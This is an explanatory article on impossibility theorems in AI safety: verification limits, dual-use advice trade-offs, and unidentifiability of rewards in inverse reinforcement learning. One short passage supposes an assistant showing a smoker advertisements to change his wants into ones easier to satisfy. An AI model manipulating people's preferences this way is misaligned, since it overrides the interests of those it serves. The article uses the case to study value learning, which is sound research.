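# Can impossibility results in value learning and oversight guide action?

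## What impossibility results claim and what they could guide

An impossibility result is a proof that no method can reach a stated goal under stated assumptions. The best-known one in computing is Alan Turing's proof from the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have since proved impossibility results about using people's behavior to infer what they want, training systems on human judgments, and checking that a finished system is safe.

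A theorem that rules out one of these goals has the most bearing on action where people have made continuing to build AI conditional on a solution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a prominent critic of AI development, argued in 2026 that the only reasonable response to the risk of extinction is to stop development until someone has solved the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions or values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes this call and argues that no general solution is available. If both claims are right, the pause would be permanent, unless "solved" can mean something weaker than a general guarantee.

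### Basic terms

Most of the theorems concern an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a chatbot. The agent's policy is the rule that fixes what it does in each situation. A reward function assigns numbers to states or actions to represent what the agent wants or what training pushes it toward. V(π) is the total reward that a policy π collects on average. The regret of π is the best attainable value minus V(π). If the best policy for a delivery robot collects 100 on average and the robot's actual policy collects 70, its regret is 30. Low regret means that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that reward function, but the agent may still behave badly if the reward function is wrong.

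Nobody knows how to write down a reward function for "be helpful" or "do no harm", so developers learn one from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to score answers in a way that predicts which one people prefer. The first model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the reward the developers intended.

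Comparing answers works only while people can tell which answer is better. In scalable oversight, a limited judge supervises systems whose work the judge cannot check directly, for instance by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. Verification is more demanding because it requires a proof that a system satisfies a written property on every input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried.

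### "Every system" and "any system"

An impossibility theorem usually shows that no single method works in every case. Readers can easily mistake this for the far stronger claim that no method works in any case.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. A program must never perform one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper has unlimited time, but every approval must rest on finite evidence that a machine can check. Suppose a program searches for a solution to some puzzle and opens the safe only if the search ends. It obeys the rule exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Running such a program for long enough will expose any violation. If the gatekeeper could also confirm every case of obedience,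 running both checks side by side would determine, for every search, whether it ever ends. Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

So no rulebook approves all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones, but some programs can still be shown safe. A program that loads a number and returns it never opens the safe, and a gatekeeper can approve every program of that form after a quick look at its text. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a toy language. Checking methods that abstain when they lack evidence settled the safety of 98.2% of them without a mistake, though these programs are very short. In a separate test on small finite models, the share of safe models that a crude checklist could approve fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the models grew from three states to five.

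Some individual programs are hard to judge too. One of Pérez-Acle's looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. The program never opens the safe, and is therefore safe, exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. A correct verdict exists, and a rulebook containing only that verdict would be right about this program, but nobody yet knows which verdict it is. The same reading applies to a theorem about networked computers that must agree on a decision even though one of them may crash. Harvard's lecture notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* explain that the proof doesn't rule out an algorithm that copes with some crashes, only one that copes with all of them.

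### Five kinds of result

Impossibility proofs differ in the obstacle they establish, and that obstacle determines which remedies are worth trying. Five kinds of obstacle recur in the AI safety literature.

- Undecidable: no procedure that always finishes gives the right answer in every case. The gatekeeper's problem is of this kind. Faster computers do not help, but a narrower class of programs may.
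- Unidentifiable: several answers fit the data equally well, however much data there is. A person's behavior, for example, fits many different combinations of wants and mistakes. Only a different sort of evidence, or a further assumption, can choose between them.
- Intractable: a correct procedure exists, but on hard instances it needs more time or memory than anyone has. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take explosively longer as the network grows.
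- Unlearnable from finite data: any finite sample leaves relevant cases open. Großmann's example is a 2026 result by Agarwal that finite observations cannot in general certify good behavior over an unlimited range of inputs. Assumptions about how untested cases resemble tested ones can narrow the gap.
- Trade-off: each of several goals is attainable, but not all of them at once. Advice that fully equips a defender may equip an attacker as well.

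Avoiding one kind of impossibility can lead to another. If the gatekeeper judges only the first T steps of each program, the problem becomes decidable, since running the program for T steps gives the answer. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct must spend essentially all T steps on some program, so the check is useless in practice when T is large.

The sorting above resembles the one in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), which lists more than forty results and conjectures. Its categories are deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. Indistinguishability matches "unidentifiable", and trade-offs and intractability appear in both. Deduction is broader than "undecidable" because it includes limits on what a formal system can prove. Induction covers inference from limited experience in general, including predicting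 other agents. The boundaries between categories are not sharp. For example, the survey classes some "unlearnability" results as deductive, because whether a learner can succeed at a task may itself be undecidable.

Their table also records whether anyone has proved each item. Several famous entries are marked "no", including Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The entry for the uncontrollability of AI has the remark "under degenerate conditions". Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out guarantees of 100%, but that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. They leave open how high a probability is enough.

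The trade-off about advice comes from Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They start from a chatbot user who asks how a coworker might try to make them unhappy, in order to be ready for it. A bully can send the same message. The formal model is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Both players know the payoffs, but they may lack the computing power to find their best strategies, and an AI without that limit advises them. Three conditions then conflict:

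1. In every game of the class, the advice lets the defender compute her best strategy.
2. In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to compute his.
3. The advice is public: both players receive it, along with everything they need to interpret it.

The proof is short. The attacker has at least as much computing power as the defender, so he can derive anything she can from public advice, including her best strategy. In the games that Mattsson and colleagues consider, which include almost all games of this form, he can then find his own best strategy by solving a system of linear equations. The result matters only if solving such a game from scratch is harder than solving the equations, as complexity theorists believe, because otherwise the attacker wouldn't need the advice. If they are right, any two of the conditions are compatible, so a developer can consider which one to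 give up. Vetting users gives up the third condition. Making advice deliberately imprecise weakens the first, but it also makes the advice less useful to honest users, and Mattsson and colleagues note that commercial pressure discourages it.

### Which premise to give up

The options are explicit in a trade-off theorem, but every impossibility result involves a choice of this sort. The philosopher of science Dardashti (2021) analyses this choice for physics in *No-Go Theorems*, where a no-go theorem is a proof that some theoretical aim cannot be achieved. In Dardashti's schema, the proof's starting points contradict the goal G, sometimes taken together with background beliefs B that were not used in the derivation. The starting points are physical assumptions P, the mathematical structure M that represents them, and the framework F within which the proof runs. At least one of these elements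 has to be given up, but the theorem does not determine which. People who want G for different reasons, or who have different confidence in P, may reasonably draw different lessons from the same proof.

For AI safety, the assumptions concern people, programs and training instead of particles. The exits stay the same, and working examples exist for each:

| What gives way | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
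| The goal | The verifier for extensions to an operating system's kernel admits only programs it can prove safe | It rejects some safe programs |
| An assumption | Ethereum, a blockchain, caps the computation in every transaction | Long computations cannot run |
| The framework | Mattsson and colleagues model players who lack facts instead of computing power | Public advice helps the defender in some games and in others cannot |
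| The mathematical structure | Probabilities replace certain inference, as Brcic and Yampolskiy recommend | Some risk of error remains |

A game with four equally likely states of the world illustrates the change of framework. Knowing the state helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. If an AI always announces the state, the defender's expected payoff is 1/2, the same as without advice. If it announces only the two states where knowing helps the defender and stays vague otherwise, her payoff rises to 3/4, even though the attacker hears everything the AI says. The example shows how much of a "fundamental" trade-off can depend on the model, though it does not refute the theorem about computing power, which concerns a different limit and a whole class of games.

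Dardashti adds that refuting a strong goal does not refute a weaker goal that the strong one would have secured. For example, a proof that no one can certify every safe system does not rule out certifying some useful safe systems. Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are, at first, "best understood as go theorems", meaning that they show which approaches remain open and are poor grounds for ending a research program. In particle physics, one theorem discouraged a line of work until researchers with other aims got around it by using a richer algebra.

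Dardashti acknowledges that this lesson has a limit. A possible way around an impossibility result may lead nowhere, and each failed attempt makes the original impossibility more credible. In physics, searching for a way around mainly uses research time, but a company that deploys a system while it searches puts other people at risk. An unexplored route is therefore a good reason to continue research but a weak one to release a product.

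### Three decisions

In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch (1989) surveyed about a hundred impossibility results in her field, in which many machines cooperate over a network, and asked what such results are good for. The most obvious use she names is to tell people when to stop trying to devise or improve an algorithm. She observes, however, that most system builders will keep trying anyway because their goals are somewhat flexible. If they cannot have a property absolutely, they may settle for having it with high enough probability, and the theorem then makes them clarify what their system achieves. The proofs also force people to state their assumptions exactly, prompt work on ways around the limit (randomized algorithms, in her field), and produce formal models that designers can reuse to specify and check software.

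Nearly everything on Lynch's list is about choosing a method. In AI safety, an impossibility result might guide three decisions, each requiring more justification than the last.

Impossibility results could first guide the choice of method. If a person's wants cannot be identified from their behavior, recording ten times more of the same behavior will not help, and a researcher should look for another source of evidence or defend an explicit assumption. A theorem showing this nearly settles the choice by itself, provided its assumptions fit the case.

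A harder decision is which kind of system to build. Pérez-Acle derives a design rule that people who write requirements should define compliance as something the program visibly does. A finite record can establish that a program called an audit routine before it wrote anything, but not that it will never do something. When a requirement must rule out a behavior entirely, the remaining choices are a conservative list of approved programs, enforcement while the program runs, or a limit on its computation. To choose among them, a designer has to know how much each restriction reduces the system's usefulness, which the proof does not quantify.

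Großmann's negative conclusions could support a halt to development, since a cautious society might decline to build a system that nobody can guarantee to be safe. Großmann instead argues that waiting for a solution that may never come would delay measures that are already needed, and wants resources to go into reducing harm and making institutions more resilient. Großmann concedes that the complexity results describe worst cases and that narrow, well-specified alignment problems may be solvable, but replies that a general guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases too. Even a system that seems "good enough" can fail many times at scale, since a failure rate of one in a million means about a thousand failures across a billion uses.

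Someone who favors a halt and someone who favors resilience can therefore accept the same theorems. They disagree about how bad the thousand failures would be, whether any would be irreversible, and what a halt would sacrifice or prevent.

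## Why behavior does not fix a rational agent's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behavior. It appeals to developers who cannot write down what they want but can demonstrate it or record other people doing it. The largest published application is in Google Maps, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026). Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on that estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Economists call the same problem "dynamic discrete choice" and study it mostly to predict how people would respond to an untried policy.

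Even if people never made mistakes, their behavior would not be enough to determine what they want. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, considered an agent that always acts optimally and an observer who knows its entire policy. Many different reward functions make that policy optimal, so the agent's reward is unidentifiable.

### Rewards that fit the same behavior

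The formal setting is an environment with a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward count γ times as much for each step of delay. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's central theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

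(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the transition probabilities under action a, P_π holds those under the agent's policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state. So the inequality means that departing from the policy once never increases this total. Every R that satisfies the inequality explains the behavior equally well.

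The reward function R = 0 is consistent with any observed behavior, because every action is optimal when all rewards are zero. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to each also leaves the optimal behavior unchanged.

A less obvious change is potential shaping, which *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) analysed. It uses any function Φ that gives each state a number, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a customer's door, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 for the street and 0 everywhere else. The robot now gets an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for entering the street and loses 5 for leaving it. If it turns straight back to the depot, the loss comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and cancels the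 bonus. The added terms cancel in the same way along any route, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. All routes from a given start therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the best route stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling can make a bad policy look optimal. Engineers can use shaping to give a learning robot hints without altering its goal. But an observer cannot tell from behavior whether a robot is rewarded only for deliveries or also gets a reward for entering the street and an offsetting penalty for leaving it.

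### When the difference starts to matter

A walker always goes left at a fork where the left path leads to a lake and the right path to a village. One reward function gives her 1 for reaching the lake, by whichever path. Another gives her 1 for taking the left path, wherever it leads. While the paths stay as they are, both functions give the same reward for everything she can do, so no record of her walks can show which one she is following. If the council reroutes the paths so that left leads to the village and right to the lake, the first function rewards going right, while the second still rewards going left.

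| | Reward for reaching the lake | Reward for taking the left path |
|---|---|---|
| Original paths | Go left | Go left |
| Swapped paths | Go right | Go left |

An assistant that only has to imitate her on the original paths can use either function. After the swap, an assistant with the wrong function gives her the wrong directions every time. But the swap also lets the observer find out what she wants by watching her next walk.

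Amin and Singh build on that opportunity. They first set aside what they call representational unidentifiability, where two reward functions express the same preferences in different numbers. An agent that gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves the same in every possible environment as one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it does not matter which is "true". They also include the zero reward in this category, since no experiment can rule it out. Experimental unidentifiability is more serious, because the two rewards produce the same behavior in the environments observed so far but would produce different behavior elsewhere.

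An experimenter who can build any environment on the same set of states can eliminate the experimental kind, to any desired precision. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay where it is or move to the other member of the pair. One environment tests all the pairs at once, so each new environment halves the number of candidates. Next, the agent in each remaining state chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α by repeated halving to find where the agent is indifferent. At that point, the state's reward equals α times the worst reward plus 1 − α times the best. The number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and an error of ε. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about twenty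 are enough.

Few experimenters have that much control, and the proof also assumes that rewards depend only on states, which excludes a preference for the left path. Amin and Singh therefore tested a weaker experimenter who can only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method that watched the agent in a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. They then picked each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, and proved that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

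### Agents that choose with some randomness

A perfectly rational agent picks the better action whether it is slightly or far better. A noisily rational agent picks better actions more often, and how often it picks each action shows how large the differences are. In the standard model, the probability of choosing action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q(s,a) is the value the agent expects from taking a and then acting as usual, and λ sets the amount of randomness.

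Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that fits such an agent. Choose any function v to serve as the value of each state. Exactly one reward function f then produces both v and the observed policy π:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and T gives their probabilities. Because v is arbitrary, one number per state remains free. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 40 unknown numbers. The choice frequencies supply only 30 independent numbers, since they must add up to 1 in each state. The observed choices reflect a mixture of immediate reward and expected future value, and an observer usually can't separate the two from a single environment. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces the result to work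 by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones.

A second environment can help, and so can a second agent with the same reward but a different discount rate. Each case supplies its own version of the equation, with its own unknown value function. Subtracting one version from the other removes the reward and leaves linear equations in the two value functions. Cao and colleagues prove that behavior then fixes the reward up to an added constant if the pair is "value-distinguishing". This means that whenever two functions w and w̃ satisfy

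w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′)

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. The tildes mark the second environment. In other words, no real shaping of the reward in one environment may coincide with a shaping in the other.

The condition tends to hold when actions have varied effects, but two environments can look different and still fail it. Suppose the walker returns to the fork after every visit. Watching her before and after the swap shows whether she likes the lake or the left path, but not how much she enjoys being at the fork compared with being at a destination, because she alternates between the two whatever she does. When two environments only just meet the condition, small errors in the estimated frequencies become large errors in the reward.

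Cao and colleagues also found that one environment can be enough to recover the reward if the task ends at a known time and the reward does not change as the end approaches. Choices at the last step are easier to interpret because only a final payoff follows them, and the observer must know that payoff. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and its actions must lead to sufficiently varied patterns of state visits.

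Economists more often supply the missing numbers by assuming the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Behavior then determines the rest. In a model of bus maintenance, the anchor could be replacing the engine, if the economist already knows what that costs. Kang calls the assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because some reward function consistent with the anchor can explain any behavior the model allows. But the anchor can still make a prediction wrong. Suppose the walker really likes the lake, and an economist sets the reward for taking the right path and for leaving either destination to zero. Only a reward for taking the left path can then explain her behavior, and that reward gives the wrong prediction once the paths swap.

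Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the split between reward and shaping instead of assuming it. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a classifier is trained to distinguish the expert's moves from an imitator's, and part of what it learns is supposed to be the reward. Kang shows that this removes the ambiguity only if the reward depends on states alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact optimum.

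### Matching the data to the use

Recovering the exact reward is often unnecessary. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for when an ambiguous answer is good enough. It treats a data source as a function f from reward functions to data, and a later use as a function g from reward functions to whatever the user needs, such as an optimal policy. The source is sufficient for the use if any two reward functions that give the same output under f also give the same output under g.

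They then derive which changes to the reward leave each kind of data unchanged. Besides shaping, they identify a change they call S′-redistribution, which raises the reward for one outcome of an action and lowers it for another so that the action's average reward stays the same. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward. The walker's two reward functions differ only in the reward for taking the left path to the village, which was impossible on the original paths.

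| Data, in unlimited supply | What it leaves open | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of a perfectly rational agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Policy of a noisily rational agent | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behavior | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of the same stretches | The same, plus rescaling and sometimes other changes that keep the order | Not always |

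Noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones, which yield only a ranking. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we can't tell from the ranking whether they would rather have coffee for certain or a coin flip between tea and water. If people sometimes choose against their preference, and do so more often when the options are close in value, we can estimate the size of the gap from their error rate. This works only if the errors follow the assumed formula.

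Each "yes" in the table assumes that the environment stays the same. Suppose instead that the transition probabilities change for some actions, and that the data leave redistribution open. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever average rewards we choose for those actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still fits all the old data. A reward learned in a simulator could therefore be arbitrarily wrong in the parts of the real world that the simulator gets slightly wrong. The theorem does not show that a learning algorithm will pick such a reward, only that the data do not rule it out. It also relies on rewards that may depend on where an action leads. If they depend only on the current state and action, redistribution disappears, but shaping remains, and the economist's mistake about the walker shows that shaping alone can make a transfer fail.

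### Agents that discount differently

The discount rate can cause the same problem as the environment. Most of the theory assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example of hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, in which an agent can buy a gym membership and exercise, or go home. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. At first, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. A "resolute" agent sticks to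 the plan, a "naïve" one buys the membership and then goes home, and a "sophisticated" one foresees this and never buys.

Skalse and Abate assume the observer knows the agent's type, its exact discount function and its full, noisy policy. They ask whether the observer can work out what the agent would do if it discounted exponentially, and so never changed its mind in this way. In general, it cannot. The theorem covers any environment that ends after a limited number of steps and in which the agent can influence whether it reaches at least one state. For every reward function, there is another that produces identical behavior but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting, unless the agent's weight for a one-step delay equals the discount factor γ.

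Shaping suggests why. A bonus of γΦ(s′) cancels only if the Φ(s′) subtracted one step later also has weight γ. If the bonus uses 0.5 and the later subtraction has weight 0.9, a difference of 0.4Φ(s′) remains, which can change a decision. So an assistant meant to help the gym-goer follow a consistent plan cannot rely on behavior from one environment, even with a perfect model of the bias. An observer who does not know the agent's biases can infer even less from that behavior.

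### Collecting data and reusing a reward

Collecting data in new environments is therefore more useful than collecting more records from the old one. One walk after the swap reveals more about the walker's reward than a million walks on the original paths. The best environments to add are those where the remaining candidate rewards would lead to different actions. The method requires that what the agent wants and how it chooses stay the same across environments, which is less plausible for a person who is still getting used to the new paths.

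A learned reward is safest to use in an environment that works like the one it was learned from. Google Maps comes close to this, because it recommends routes on the kind of roads its travelers had already driven. Economists often have to make predictions about environments that work differently. Rawat and Rust describe a model that estimated Danish consumers' preferences when the tax on new cars was among the highest in the world and had varied little, then predicted what would happen under other rates. Such a prediction applies the estimated preferences to an environment with no data, so it depends on the assumption used to choose one reward function among those that fit the observed behavior.

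Some recent work tries to learn only a reward that is good enough for its purpose. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks one that preserves how players respond to each other, but finds that data from one fixed pair of policies may not be enough even for that. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how much regret the ambiguity could cause. They consider every reward function that fits the data and choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the walker's two reward functions are the only candidates after the swap, that policy is to flip a coin between the paths, which has a regret of 1/2 whichever function is true. This approach may be impractical in large environments, since *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that nobody can efficiently estimate the full set of rewards that fit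 the data there. When the worst-case regret is too large, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee. For the walker, one observation on the new paths would reduce the regret to zero.

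## Inferring preferences when the agent's rationality is unknown

The results about rational agents assume that the observer knows how the agent's preferences lead to its actions. Nobody knows this about people. Suppose a man smokes on his breaks at work, never smokes at home, and says yes when anyone asks whether he wants to quit. He may want to quit but give in to temptation at work, or he may enjoy smoking at work and tell people what they like to hear. An assistant trying to help him should hide the cigarettes in the first case and leave him alone in the second.

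Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an observer cannot answer such questions from behavior alone, even knowing what the man would do and say in every possible situation.

### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which maps the reward function to behavior and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner would produce that behavior when given that reward. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.

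The one-line proof uses a planner p that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. No sensible account of a person would ignore what the person wants, but an observer who rejects p for that reason is relying on a belief about how people work that did not come from the observed behavior.

Three compatible pairs are easy to construct for any policy. For the smoker, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | What would serve him best |
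|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: behaves this way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to him |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for any alternative | Cigarettes at work, none at home |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for any alternative | Cigarettes at home, none at work |

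All three pairs predict his behavior perfectly, including his answer when someone asks about quitting. Every action he takes is correct under the greedy pair and a mistake under the anti-greedy pair.

Watching an agent in a new environment often reduces ambiguity about its preferences if the observer knows it is rational, but may not if its rationality is unknown. If the walker turns right after the council swaps her paths, an observer who knows that she is rational can conclude that she wants the lake, but one who doesn't can still believe that she wants to take the left path and turned right by mistake.

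How much could the ignorance cost? Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The reason is that if R is a candidate, so is −R. Suppose the best policy collects 100 under R and the worst collects −100. An assistant whose policy collects 30 has a regret of 70 if R is right. If −R is right, the best policy collects 100 and the assistant's collects −30, for a regret of 130. The two regrets add up to 200 whatever policy the assistant follows, so one of them is at least 100. This worst-case result shows how badly the assistant could do, but it doesn't show that people's actual wants are anywhere near the worst case.

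### Why the simplest explanation is no safer

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, is not enough to infer an agent's preferences from its behavior when its rationality is unknown. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest program that produces a description of an object.

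If a pair (p, R) fits the policy π, then applying p to R produces π. "Apply the planner to the reward" is a very short instruction, so K(π) is at most slightly larger than K(p, R). Each of the three odd pairs can be built from π with another short instruction, such as "reward whatever π does", so their complexity is at most slightly larger than K(π). Therefore no pair that fits π, including the sensible one that we would endorse on reflection, can be much simpler than the odd ones.

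The sensible pair is probably much more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists asked which choice was rational in a famous puzzle about gambles, people gave different answers, and some changed theirs after hearing an argument. So a sensible pair contains information about the person judging as well as the person being judged. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that the sensible pair is more complex as a conjecture with supporting evidence.

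Another part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) fits the behavior, then so does a pair with reward −R and a planner that pursues the opposite of any reward it receives. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a man who values his health but is sometimes weak from one who values illness but usually pursues the opposite.

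Changing the measure of simplicity helps little. Armstrong and Mindermann counted a program's running time as well as its length, and the indifferent pair was still among the simplest. Choosing the simplest reward function gives the zero reward, and choosing the simplest planner gives the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex probably wouldn't rule out a combination that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others.

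Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the argument has a weak point, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every rival takes a million symbols. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as negating a reward or picking the largest number are short, and what counts as short enough is a matter of intuition. This makes the claim about simplicity less secure than the theorem about planners. Still, anyone who picks a language because the sensible explanation is short in it has already assumed which explanation is right.

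### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are premises about what a person values or how rational the person is. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In the language of probability, the chance of seeing behavior π from someone with reward R is

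P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. Without P(p), a prior belief about which planners people have, the left side has no value and the observer cannot begin to update.

People judge each other's wants and weaknesses every day, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They think there are many options to explore between assuming almost nothing and assuming that everyone is rational apart from some noise.

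The choice of assumption also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an assistant shows the smoker advertisements until he smokes at home as well. Everything he does fits both a pair that describes a rational man whose wants have changed and a pair that describes a man with his old wants, whose planner the advertisements have overridden. An assistant that gives even a small probability to the first pair may find it worthwhile to change him, if it can give him new wants that are very easy to satisfy and do little harm by the standard of his old ones.

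Economists have faced a similar gap in their work on well-being. They have traditionally observed what people choose and assumed that people are fully rational, as Kőszegi and Rabin explain in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. But Kőszegi and Rabin's chapter *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) starts from the observation that people sometimes do things they would not do if they could fully assess the consequences.

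Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that even if people were perfectly rational, unlimited data on their choices alone could never reveal which situations make them better off. For example, a woman might give money whenever a charity collector knocks because refusing would make her feel guilty. Her choices show that she prefers giving to refusing once someone has asked, but not whether she is better off when nobody knocks. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* develops this problem for cases where guilt, pride or the effort of deciding is part of what the person cares about. Kőszegi and Rabin propose adding assumptions or another kind of data, such as measures of happiness, so that choices can help identify both preferences and mistakes.

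Two other economists, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, proposed a framework that assumes less. It counts one option as better for a person than another if the person never picks the other when both are available. When the person's choices conflict, it leaves the two options unranked. An analyst can rank more options by excluding choices the person made while confused, but someone has to decide which choices those are.

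Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the agent's beliefs, or assume the beliefs and infer the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form that beliefs could take, they could then infer what servers believed about their chances with each direction of serve. More often, economists assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and then estimate the reward. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it rules out from the start the possibility that a smoker is overconfident.

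### Learning the biases from data

If guessing people's biases is risky, perhaps a neural network could learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated agents that moved around small grids with seven rewarded or penalized squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type also had a version that chose with some randomness. After a network learned to imitate the agents' planning, the researchers worked backward through it to find the rewards.

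Because of the impossibility theorem, Shah and colleagues had to make assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. That doesn't rule out the pair in which both the planner and the reward are negated, so they also made one of two further assumptions. In one version, they assumed that they knew the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. In the other, they knew none of the rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal, and they trained the network on a perfect planner before showing it the biased behavior.

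They scored each method by how much of the available reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred reward function. The averages over the twelve types of agent were:

| Method | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that the agent is rational with noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases, most rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
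| Learn the biases with no such start | 2.6% |

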